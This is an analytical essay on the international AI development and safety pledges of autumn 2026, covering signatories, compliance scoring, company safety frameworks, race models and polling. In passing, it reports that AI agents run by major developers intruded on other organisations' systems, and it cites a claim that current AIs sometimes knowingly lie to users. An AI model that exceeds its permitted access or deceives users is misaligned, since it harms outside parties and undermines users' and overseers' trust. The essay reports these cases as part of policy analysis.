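Thirty-eight countries signed at least one of four texts in autumn 2026. The Kyoto Vision and the San Francisco Declaration are about advancing AI development, and the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration are about safety. Seven of the countries signed at least one of each kind.

| Country | Kyoto Vision | San Francisco Declaration | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
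|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | | Yes | Yes | |
| Germany | Yes | | Yes | |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | | Yes | |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | | Yes |

Another 14 countries, including the United States, India and Italy, signed only development texts. Seventeen, including Canada, France and Kenya, signed only safety texts. No country signed all four texts. These figures use the Call's original list of 21 September. About ten more countries had joined by November, so the real overlap may be larger.

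South Korea's position is surprising, given that it co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit and has its own AI safety institute. In autumn 2026 it endorsed the Kyoto Vision and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but it was not among the first signatories of the Call or on the Dutch government's list for Paris.

The overlap is larger when other agreements are included. Finland's president helped launch the Call in September. On 29 October, the White House published a Technology Prosperity Deal with Finland, which signed the Paris Declaration eleven days later. The European Commission signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica in June, and the Commission's president signed the Call three months later. Germany, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration in the week after its launch, but no published list shows that they did.

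Six countries signed both the Kyoto Vision and the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Four of them also signed a safety text that the United States had not signed. So governments can join American technology projects without adopting the American position on international AI safety.

Fewer governments have signed the more demanding declarations, but invitations explain part of the difference. The New Delhi declaration, which asks almost nothing, eventually attracted 90 countries. ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026), a report from 21 February, already included the United States, Britain, China and France among 88 countries and international organisations. The Paris Declaration of 2026 has nine governments. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) gives 25 signatories for the group's founding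 declaration and ten at San Francisco, but San Francisco was a founders' retreat, and the other governments may not have been there.

### Consistency, hedging or cheap signatures

A government can sign both kinds of pledge without hypocrisy. It can want better AI tools for its scientists and also want someone to check whether the most powerful models can help make weapons. Britain and Japan, for example, both have government institutes that evaluate models, and both have scientists and companies that need compute. Their signatures would be hard to reconcile only if they had promised both to speed up frontier models and to hold them back, and none of these texts limits frontier development.

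Hedging is a better explanation for Kazakhstan, which also helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organisation and has good reasons to stay friendly with every possible supplier. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are much richer, but they also depend on advanced chips made elsewhere. For countries like these, signing both a safety text and a development text is partly a way to get invited to the next meeting, whatever its subject.

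Germany may not have had a unified strategy. Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed the Call 13 days before Germany endorsed the Kyoto Vision, which science ministers handled. Different parts of a government often handle such texts, and when a text contains no budget or legal duty, nobody has to decide which department's priorities come first.

That is the best argument for thinking that signing has few drawbacks for a government, and it applies to all seven countries to some degree. But signing can still cause political trouble. Norway, which helped launch the Call, had not yet considered whether to join the Kyoto Vision when its national academy of science demanded an open rejection. Endorsing the Vision would now put the government in conflict with the country's own scientists. If signing had no drawbacks, far more governments would have signed both kinds of pledge.

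## Do these pledges change what governments and companies do?

Governments usually act in line with their AI pledges, but they had planned much of this action before making them. Companies changed more visibly. After the Seoul summit, several published their first safety frameworks, some just before the deadline. However, the leading developers have since weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. This evidence comes from earlier pledges because the texts of autumn 2026 are too recent to test.

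### Scoring summit promises

Since G20 summits began in 2008, the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has reported on whether governments keep their leaders' promises. Using the same method as its sister group for the G7, it chooses a sample of a summit's commitments and searches public documents and news reports for what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for keeping a commitment in full, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives the formula for converting an average score S into a percentage, P = 50 × (S + 1).

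At Kananaskis in 2025, for example, G7 leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, including access to compute. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave six of the eight members +1, and Japan and the United States 0. The average is +0.75, which converts to 87.5%, rounded to 88%. A member that has started something gets 50%, so a group in which nobody had finished anything could still score 50%, and a score of 88% does not mean that the G7 did 88% of what it promised.

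The table shows recent results on AI and digital subjects from these two reports and from Raina and Batra (2024) in the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*.

| Summit | Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| G20, New Delhi, 2023 | Promote cooperation and discussion on governing AI | 100% |
| G20, Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | Work with digital platforms on transparency | 79% |
| G7, Kananaskis, 2025 | Work with developing countries to close digital divides | 94% |
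| G7, Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain AI programmes for smaller firms | 88% |
| G7, Kananaskis, 2025 | Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

G20 members have a good record of complying with their digital commitments. Their compliance has averaged 75% since 2008, compared with 71% across all subjects, according to Kirton (2026) in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*.

A government may need to do very little to contribute to a perfect score like New Delhi's. Under the scoring rules, promoting cooperation "does not have to be a new initiative", and a verbal affirmation can count. The first evidence cited for Argentina was a seminar on web accessibility and AI, held ten days after the summit but presumably planned before it. The evidence also included the American-led UN resolution of March 2024, which passed without a vote, so any UN member could have claimed it.

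The scorers set out to measure only whether governments did what they had promised. Their method cannot show whether a promise changed anything, because it does not compare what a government did with what it would have done without the promise.

The sample probably also makes governments look more compliant than they are. Wu and Kaur's report covers 13 of the 174 Rio commitments, and the group selects only commitments on which members could make some progress within a year. Vague promises also tend to score well. At Kananaskis, "taking actions that support biological diversity" scored 100%. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, one of the few on the list that required leaders to produce something specific.

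The American scores suggest that what a government wants matters more than what its country has promised. President Joe Biden agreed to the Rio commitments in November 2024, but Trump was in office for most of the following year, and the United States scored 27%, the lowest of any member. It scored 73% on the Kananaskis commitments, which Trump's administration had accepted. The comparison is rough because the two sets of commitments cover different subjects.

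Kirton finds that G20 members often comply best on subjects where they make many promises. Macroeconomic policy, for instance, has the most commitments (530) and the highest compliance (81%). He thinks this supports making more promises, but governments may promise most where they already intend to act.

### Budgets, programmes and compute

Another way to test a development pledge is to ask whether a particular budget or programme would exist without the pledge. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a page from Canada's industry department (ISED), helps with this by listing what G7 members say they are doing to carry out the roadmap, which their leaders adopted on 17 June 2025.

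The sums are large, but many of the listed measures are older than the promise. Germany's €3.5 billion of AI spending goes back to 2018. Britain launched its £2 billion AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, and Japan passed its AI Act that May. Canada lists C$925.6 million for compute and for AI in public services, but C$800 million of that comes from money it had already set aside. Because the leaders promised to "sustain" investment, a government can keep the promise by continuing a programme that the promise did not create.

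Eight days after the leaders' statement, Canada announced a fund to help smaller firms pay for compute. *G7 leaders reaffirm support for responsible AI deployment*, an article from the Canadian law firm MLT Aikins, presents the fund as support for the roadmap, but also notes that it is part of a C$2 billion national compute strategy that Canada launched in 2024. The summit may have influenced when Canada announced the fund, but it cannot have been the source of the money.

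Some results did come from the pledge. In December 2025 the G7 (2025) industry and technology ministers published a blueprint on AI for smaller firms, "responding to commitments" in the leaders' statement. Canada also produced a toolkit and planned to invite proposals for a talent exchange. No government was likely to create these joint products alone, and they cost little.

Italy's AI Hub for Sustainable Development comes closest to shared compute of anything on the list, because it includes a programme to give African innovators computing power. Italy launched it in June 2025 to follow through on its 2024 G7 presidency. Joint projects can also be fragile. The United States suspended its Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain after three months.

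### The EU's delay as a test of cause

In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is consistent with the G20's call for regulatory restraint in the Carolina Principles, but that does not show that the Principles led to it.

The G20 texts could not have caused the EU's delay, because the amendment came first. It was part of a package called the Digital Omnibus and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The G20 ministers agreed their texts at Chapel Hill on 2 September. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

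American pressure over tariffs may still have contributed both to the delay and to Europe's acceptance of the Principles. If so, the Principles themselves had no additional effect. The delay may even have made them easier to accept, since the Commission had already given companies more time.

The G7 roadmap fails the same test. ISED's list includes the EU's AI Continent Action Plan, which has "regulatory simplification" as one of its five pillars, but the Commission published that plan in April 2025, two months before the leaders met.

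Comparing dates can only rule out possible causes. If the EU relaxes the AI Act again in 2027, the Carolina Principles will be a possible reason, but only documents or officials' testimony could show that they influenced the decision.

### What companies did after promising the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They included testing models with outside experts, protecting model weights from theft and marking AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done what it promised.

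The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only that July, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These figures depend on what companies disclosed as well as what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it secures its model weights. Some companies develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to secure. The companies probably did better than 53%, but nobody knows by how much, because the White House created no way to monitor them.

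The study does not show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and may have been the most inclined to do this work anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly to show whether the pledge changed their behavior. The 2026 Paris signatories did not promise such a report.

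### What became of the Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments, which twenty companies eventually signed, are easier to check because the frameworks were due before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen signatories had not done everything they had promised.

By May 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, still listed twelve in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* at the end of the year. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. These include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025)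 also notes. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones.

The best evidence that any of these pledges had an effect is the dates when companies published their safety frameworks. Anthropic had a framework eight months before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had theirs by then, so those three promised something they had already done. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, which is hard to explain without the pledge's deadline.

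The frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The standard is severe, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. However, a company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal without inventing anything.

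The frameworks leave companies the most freedom where a firm promise would burden them most. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and who can veto a release is often unclear. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to hiring outsiders to check whether each company follows its own framework.

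#### The 2026 grades

In the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and the grades are judgements, so the differences between companies are more informative than the grades themselves. The table shows each company's grade for safety frameworks and its record on the Seoul commitments.

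| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Z.ai, which signed at Seoul, has the same grade as Alibaba, which did not. Mistral, which also signed, has the same grade as DeepSeek, which did not. Two pairs of companies are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that signing improves a company's practices if the company never publishes the document it promised.

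#### The retreat from pausing

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic changed its pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards.

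At Seoul, the companies promised to hold back models that were too dangerous, and they made no exception for cases where competitors carried on. A company can still reasonably argue that pausing alone does little good if a less careful competitor continues. The companies also had the right to change their approach later, which made the promise easier to weaken.

The voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The EU and California are working on replacements. Developers that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still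 unclear what counts as a violation.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as these legal deadlines approached. So by 2026, companies were more likely to be updating their frameworks because of the law than because of a promise they had made two years earlier.

### How a non-binding text might still work

Sceptics think a non-binding pledge merely records what its signatories already meant to do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar argument about treaties in 1996. They suggested that states comply so well because most of the agreements they sign require little more than what they would have done anyway. Defenders of non-binding pledges say these can change conduct in several ways, even without a court to enforce them.

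The simplest effect of these agreements is a shared definition. Congress borrowed the OECD's definition of AI, and the EU's AI Act says that its own definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. Both would have legislated without the OECD, but probably in different words. The effect is lasting, though it is more on which systems a law covers than on how strict the law is.

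A summit agreement can also lead to work that continues after the summit ends. The International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes both grew out of the summits. The institutes themselves are less clear evidence that pledges change what governments do, because Britain's began as a government taskforce that was already testing frontier models before the Bletchley summit.

An international text may also give officials, legislators or campaigners leverage in domestic arguments. The best example is the laws on safety frameworks, which require a kind of document that companies had first promised voluntarily. The Seoul pledge probably helped but was not essential, since California legislators had proposed a similar requirement three months before the summit. The pledge made it harder for companies to claim that writing a framework was impractical.

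Defenders of these pledges most often say they work through reputation, but the evidence is mixed. Stelling and colleagues cite research that companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. But Mistral promised a framework at Seoul, still had not published one two years later, and came last in the 2026 index. When it signed the Paris Declaration that November, France welcomed the new promise despite the broken one.

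The evidence suggests that development pledges change little. Most of the budgets and laws that governments present as results came before the pledge or would probably have followed without it. Governments already want investment, jobs and better public services, so they need little encouragement from other countries to pursue them. The exceptions are definitions and joint products, such as the G7's blueprint.

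Safety pledges have changed behavior more than agreements to advance AI development have, mainly because companies at Seoul promised specific documents by a fixed date, and several of them had not yet produced any. The pledge led to those documents and helped prepare the way for laws, but it is much harder to identify a model that a company held back because of it. Governments did less well with their own safety promises. For example, ministers at Seoul planned risk thresholds, but leaders in Paris left them out.

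The Paris Declaration of 2026 will allow a better test, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed it but Google and Meta did not. If only the signatories can demonstrate working shutdown mechanisms by the end of 2027, the declaration may be part of the reason. Companies that sign may have been more careful to begin with, so researchers would need to record now which shutdown mechanisms each of the five can already demonstrate.

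## Is it wise for states to promise faster AI development?

Development pledges have barely changed what governments do at home, but rivals may still react to them. A government that promises to win a race gives its competitors a reason to hurry, even if it spends nothing extra.

Whether such promises are wise depends on what a government wants to speed up. It can spread existing AI to more hospitals, firms and schools, or it can help developers build more powerful models sooner. Supporters of speed mostly describe the benefits of spreading existing AI, while opponents mostly fear what more powerful models will do.

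### Arguments for speed

The largest hoped-for gains are in medicine. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. If he is even partly right, a government that slows this work will leave some people to die of diseases that AI could have helped cure. But new drugs also need clinical trials, which take years even when AI finds the molecule quickly. Amodei doesn't think the prospect of cures justifies going as fast as possible. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he called for a more moderate pace in September 2026.

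Faster economic growth would also be valuable. If two economies start at the same size, one that grows by 3% a year will be about 10% larger after a decade than one that grows by 2%, which would pay for a lot of pensions and hospitals. Much of that growth would have to come from ordinary firms using AI well, so governments may get more of it by training workers than by speeding up the leading developers.

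The G20 ministers alluded to another argument at Chapel Hill when they mentioned the "opportunity cost" of delay. Officials get blamed for deaths caused by a dangerous product they approved, but rarely for deaths that a product they delayed would have prevented. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars could halve that number, each year of delay would mean about 20,000 more deaths.

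This argument is strong for products that regulators can withdraw if something goes wrong, but weaker when a delay might prevent a permanent disaster. Suppose AI would bring the same benefit every year for a century. A one-year delay would lose one hundredth of the total benefit, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. This calculation leaves out people who die during the delay, and it assumes that someone uses the extra year to make AI safer. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about technology in general, with a far longer future in mind.

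Michael Kratsios argued in New Delhi that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches large companies. Some evidence from privacy law supports this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. The websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop small ones, so the market became more concentrated, though this effect had faded by the end of 2018. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small firms. California's SB 53, for instance, requires safety frameworks only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. At the frontier, the cost of compute is also a far bigger barrier to small competitors than the cost of a safety test.

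The most influential argument in Washington is about China. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, as saying that if the United States licensed AI the way it licenses medicines, "we could lose this AI race to China". A month earlier, one of Trump's economic advisers had said the administration was considering such a system. Sacks is right that approval takes time, but whether the delay is dangerous depends on what the race is for and how the competitors behave.

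### Arguments against

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thinks developers are already moving faster than their safeguards, and wrote in September that companies "have already lost control of their products". The summer's accidents at least partly support him. Hendrix notes that AI agents run by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic intruded on other organisations' systems. Evaluators need time to find out what a model can do, and developers need time to fix what the evaluators find. If a more powerful model appears every few months, that work may never catch up. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders in September.

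Defenders of faster development can answer that researchers learn how powerful models fail by working with them, so a long pause would leave safety researchers studying old systems. They can add that if only careful developers paused, careless ones would take the lead. Both points have merit, but they justify a pace that lets researchers use what they learn before the next model arrives, not a promise to go faster.

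Promises of light regulation could also discourage laws that a country needs. A minister who opposes a bill on model testing can claim that it would break an international commitment, even if the agreement has an exception for new problems. Laws often take years to pass, so a government that waits for a disaster before it starts drafting will be late. Aguirre wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate other industries, and promises of light regulation make that harder to defend. But the effect is probably small, since nobody has identified a law that such a promise stopped.

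### Positions in between

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people who expect superintelligence to transform everything ignore how slowly organisations change. They think some of the AI industry's strongest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing the technology as the main way to keep society safe. Other critics, they argue, treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and so defend arrangements that deserve reform.

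Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain their alternative. Optimists say AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptics that trials are slow, but ask whether the delay can be reduced, for example by doing more of the testing on computers. They also want society to become more resilient to attacks and accidents, so that safety does not depend only on making each model behave well.

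Under this approach, a health minister could commit to faster trials, and an interior minister to better-protected hospitals and power grids. Those promises would be easier to check than a general promise to advance AI, and they would still be useful if progress at the frontier slowed.

The approach relies partly on a forecast that human organisations will set the pace of change. Kapoor and Narayanan, who compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, still expect this. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Such results can go out of date within months, and they plan to repeat the tests regularly.

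The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo is far more worried about the models themselves. The British magazine Prospect contrasts his views with those of Narayanan and Kapoor, and reports his claim that current AIs sometimes knowingly lie to their users. If he is right, the slowness of institutions is not very reassuring. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a diagnostic tool may take just as long to repair its computer security, while a rogue agent or a criminal can act without waiting for approval. Hasty reform also has risks. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) agrees with much of the essay but concedes that organisations that redesign themselves quickly can break controls they later wish they had kept.

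Some people deny that regulation and innovation conflict. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in 2025, he said the state had shown that it could protect communities while its AI industry kept growing. Aviation is a good precedent, because strict safety rules helped make passengers willing to fly. Some survey evidence also fits this view. In a poll of nearly 14,000 people by the firm Mandate, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. Most of the continent has stricter AI laws than America or Britain, though that may not explain the difference.

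This position holds for many rules but not for every decision. For example, an extra month of testing delays a model by a month, and somebody has to decide whether the testing is worth the delay.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the kind of race that Sacks describes. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by luck, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

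Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none knows its own capability or any other team's. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ is the highest capability a team can have. Beating a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it also makes its own victory more dangerous, and because it already had a 1/n chance of winning, it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of s = µ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, they keep complete safety.

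The formula gives these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues model AI development as a race, which becomes safer when competitors are less hostile to each other and more dangerous when there are more of them. They therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging rival projects. The risk in their model also falls when winning depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

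The most surprising result from Armstrong and colleagues is that giving teams more information can raise the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability, and it stays at 67% if everyone's capability is public. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have more reason to take risks. This is awkward for safety pledges, whose signatories often promise to publish what their models can do. But developers can also publish evidence of how careful they are, which Armstrong and colleagues did not model. They acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

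When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. This supports part of Sacks's argument, since a state with a large lead can be careful without being overtaken. But the lead improves safety only if the state uses it that way. Trump says the United States is ahead of China "by a lot", Dahlkamp reports, yet he has rejected calls to slow down. In the model, American chip restrictions could raise safety by increasing the American lead, or lower it by increasing enmity.

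### An example with two states

A simpler example shows why promises could matter. Two equally capable states each choose to be careful or hasty. A careful winner poses no risk, but a hasty winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster worth 0 to both states. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and the table shows each state's average result for two values of losing.

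| What the states do | If losing is worth 0 | If losing is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.5 each | 0.9 each |
| Only one is hasty | 0.8 for the hasty state, 0 for the careful one | 0.8 for the hasty state, 0.64 for the careful one |
| Both are hasty | 0.4 each | 0.72 each |

When losing is worth nothing, each state does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so even sensible governments will both rush. Each then gets a payoff of 0.4, when each would have got 0.5 if both had been careful.

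When losing is worth 0.8, a state that expects its rival to be careful should be careful too, since that is worth 0.9 and rushing is worth 0.8. If it expects its rival to rush, it should also rush, since that is worth 0.72 and being careful is worth 0.64. Both states being careful and both rushing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other to be careful. A state should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 45% likely to be careful. If losing were worth 0.9, about 21% would be enough.

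Promises to share the benefits of AI could therefore reduce racing if the rival believes them. Most existing promises of access would do little to slow the race, because they offer benefits to countries that are not in it. The founders of Pax Silica promised trusted partners access, which gives China no reason to worry less about losing. The United States also cut off its allies' access to two Anthropic models in June, so China would have good reason to doubt an American promise to share.

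Promises to win may have the opposite effect. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", Hendrix reports, and he has described a race for "global dominance", according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). A Chinese official who takes this literally will conclude that losing is worth very little. Beijing may dismiss some of these statements as talk for American voters, but it has less reason to dismiss the chip restrictions.

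Care is also easier to sustain when governments believe the danger is greater. With a 10% risk, care can be stable only if losing is worth at least 0.8. That threshold falls to 0.6 with a 20% risk and to zero with a 50% risk. Joint research that convinced both governments of a serious danger could therefore reduce racing even if they remained hostile to each other.

### What the model leaves out

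Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would have uncertain information, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their precautions over time. Their model also has a single finish line and one kind of disaster. But developers release one AI model after another, so a state can respond later to a rival's haste, and the prospect of that response may encourage care now. Small accidents can also frighten governments before a large one happens, as they did in the summer of 2026.

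The model doesn't include a government, although one reader suggested adding a regulator in a LessWrong discussion of it, *AI arms race*. A state can force every developer on its territory to take the same precautions, which would remove the race between its own companies but not the race with foreign ones. A race between states may also bring instability and a greater chance of war between great powers, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI race*.

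#### Spreading AI is not the same as racing

The race model applies to a technology whose first builder gets a disproportionate share of the benefits. Its most important omission is that much of what governments promise to speed up doesn't work this way. When a clinic in Kenya starts using an existing AI system to read scans, it doesn't prevent a clinic in China from doing the same. The likely harms are mistakes that a medical regulator knows how to look for, and the clinic can stop using the system.

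The race argument applies mainly to frontier models. Developers learn what a new frontier model can do only by building and testing it, and an accident can harm people in other countries. Being first may also bring a large military or commercial advantage.

In the development pledges of autumn 2026, most clauses with a clear purpose aim to spread the use of AI, for example by adopting it in public services, training workers and giving scientists better tools. Promises about compute are harder to classify because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a frontier model. Promises of light regulation usually cover both the use of AI and the development of frontier models unless the signatories exclude frontier models, which they have not done.

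Spreading AI also indirectly advances the frontier, because customers' payments help finance the next model. A dangerous model also does more harm when more people have it. But a government could reduce these problems by promising to spread only models that have passed an independent evaluation. It could also limit its promises of regulatory restraint to ordinary uses. A hospital that wants help reading scans would lose very little under these limits.

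### Public opinion on the pace of AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults by the research centre AP-NORC. In it, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly.

Other pollsters found similar opinions. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The range is wide partly because the pollsters worded their questions differently. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, examines the effect of wording in five surveys about AI in general. Many people choose a neutral answer when they can, as 37% did in a Pew survey, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey.

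Americans still want some of what development pledges offer. In an AP-NORC poll, about half said promoting innovation should be a high priority for the government, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it about keeping AI under human control. In Pew's June survey, 43% thought it very or extremely important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% thought it not too or not at all important.

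Most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research in April preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Swartz gives no percentages for that question, and the choice is simpler than the one governments face, since strict rules would not necessarily make a country lose its lead.

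Europeans also tend to put regulation first. In YouGov's 2025 survey *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*, between 55% and 73% of respondents in each of seven EU countries thought effective regulation was more important than encouraging development. Opinion on speed was less one-sided. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025*, about 33% of Europeans found technological change in general too fast and 20% found it too slow.

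People elsewhere are often more hopeful. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) identifies Southeast Asia as consistently the most optimistic region. But optimism about AI does not mean that people want it to develop faster. Pew also surveyed 37 countries and found that more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

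These polls are a poor guide to which development pledges people would support. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI technology in general, so people who answered "too fast" may have been thinking of rogue agents, a new data centre nearby or a chatbot at work. Someone who wants OpenAI to slow down may still want the local hospital to buy better software.
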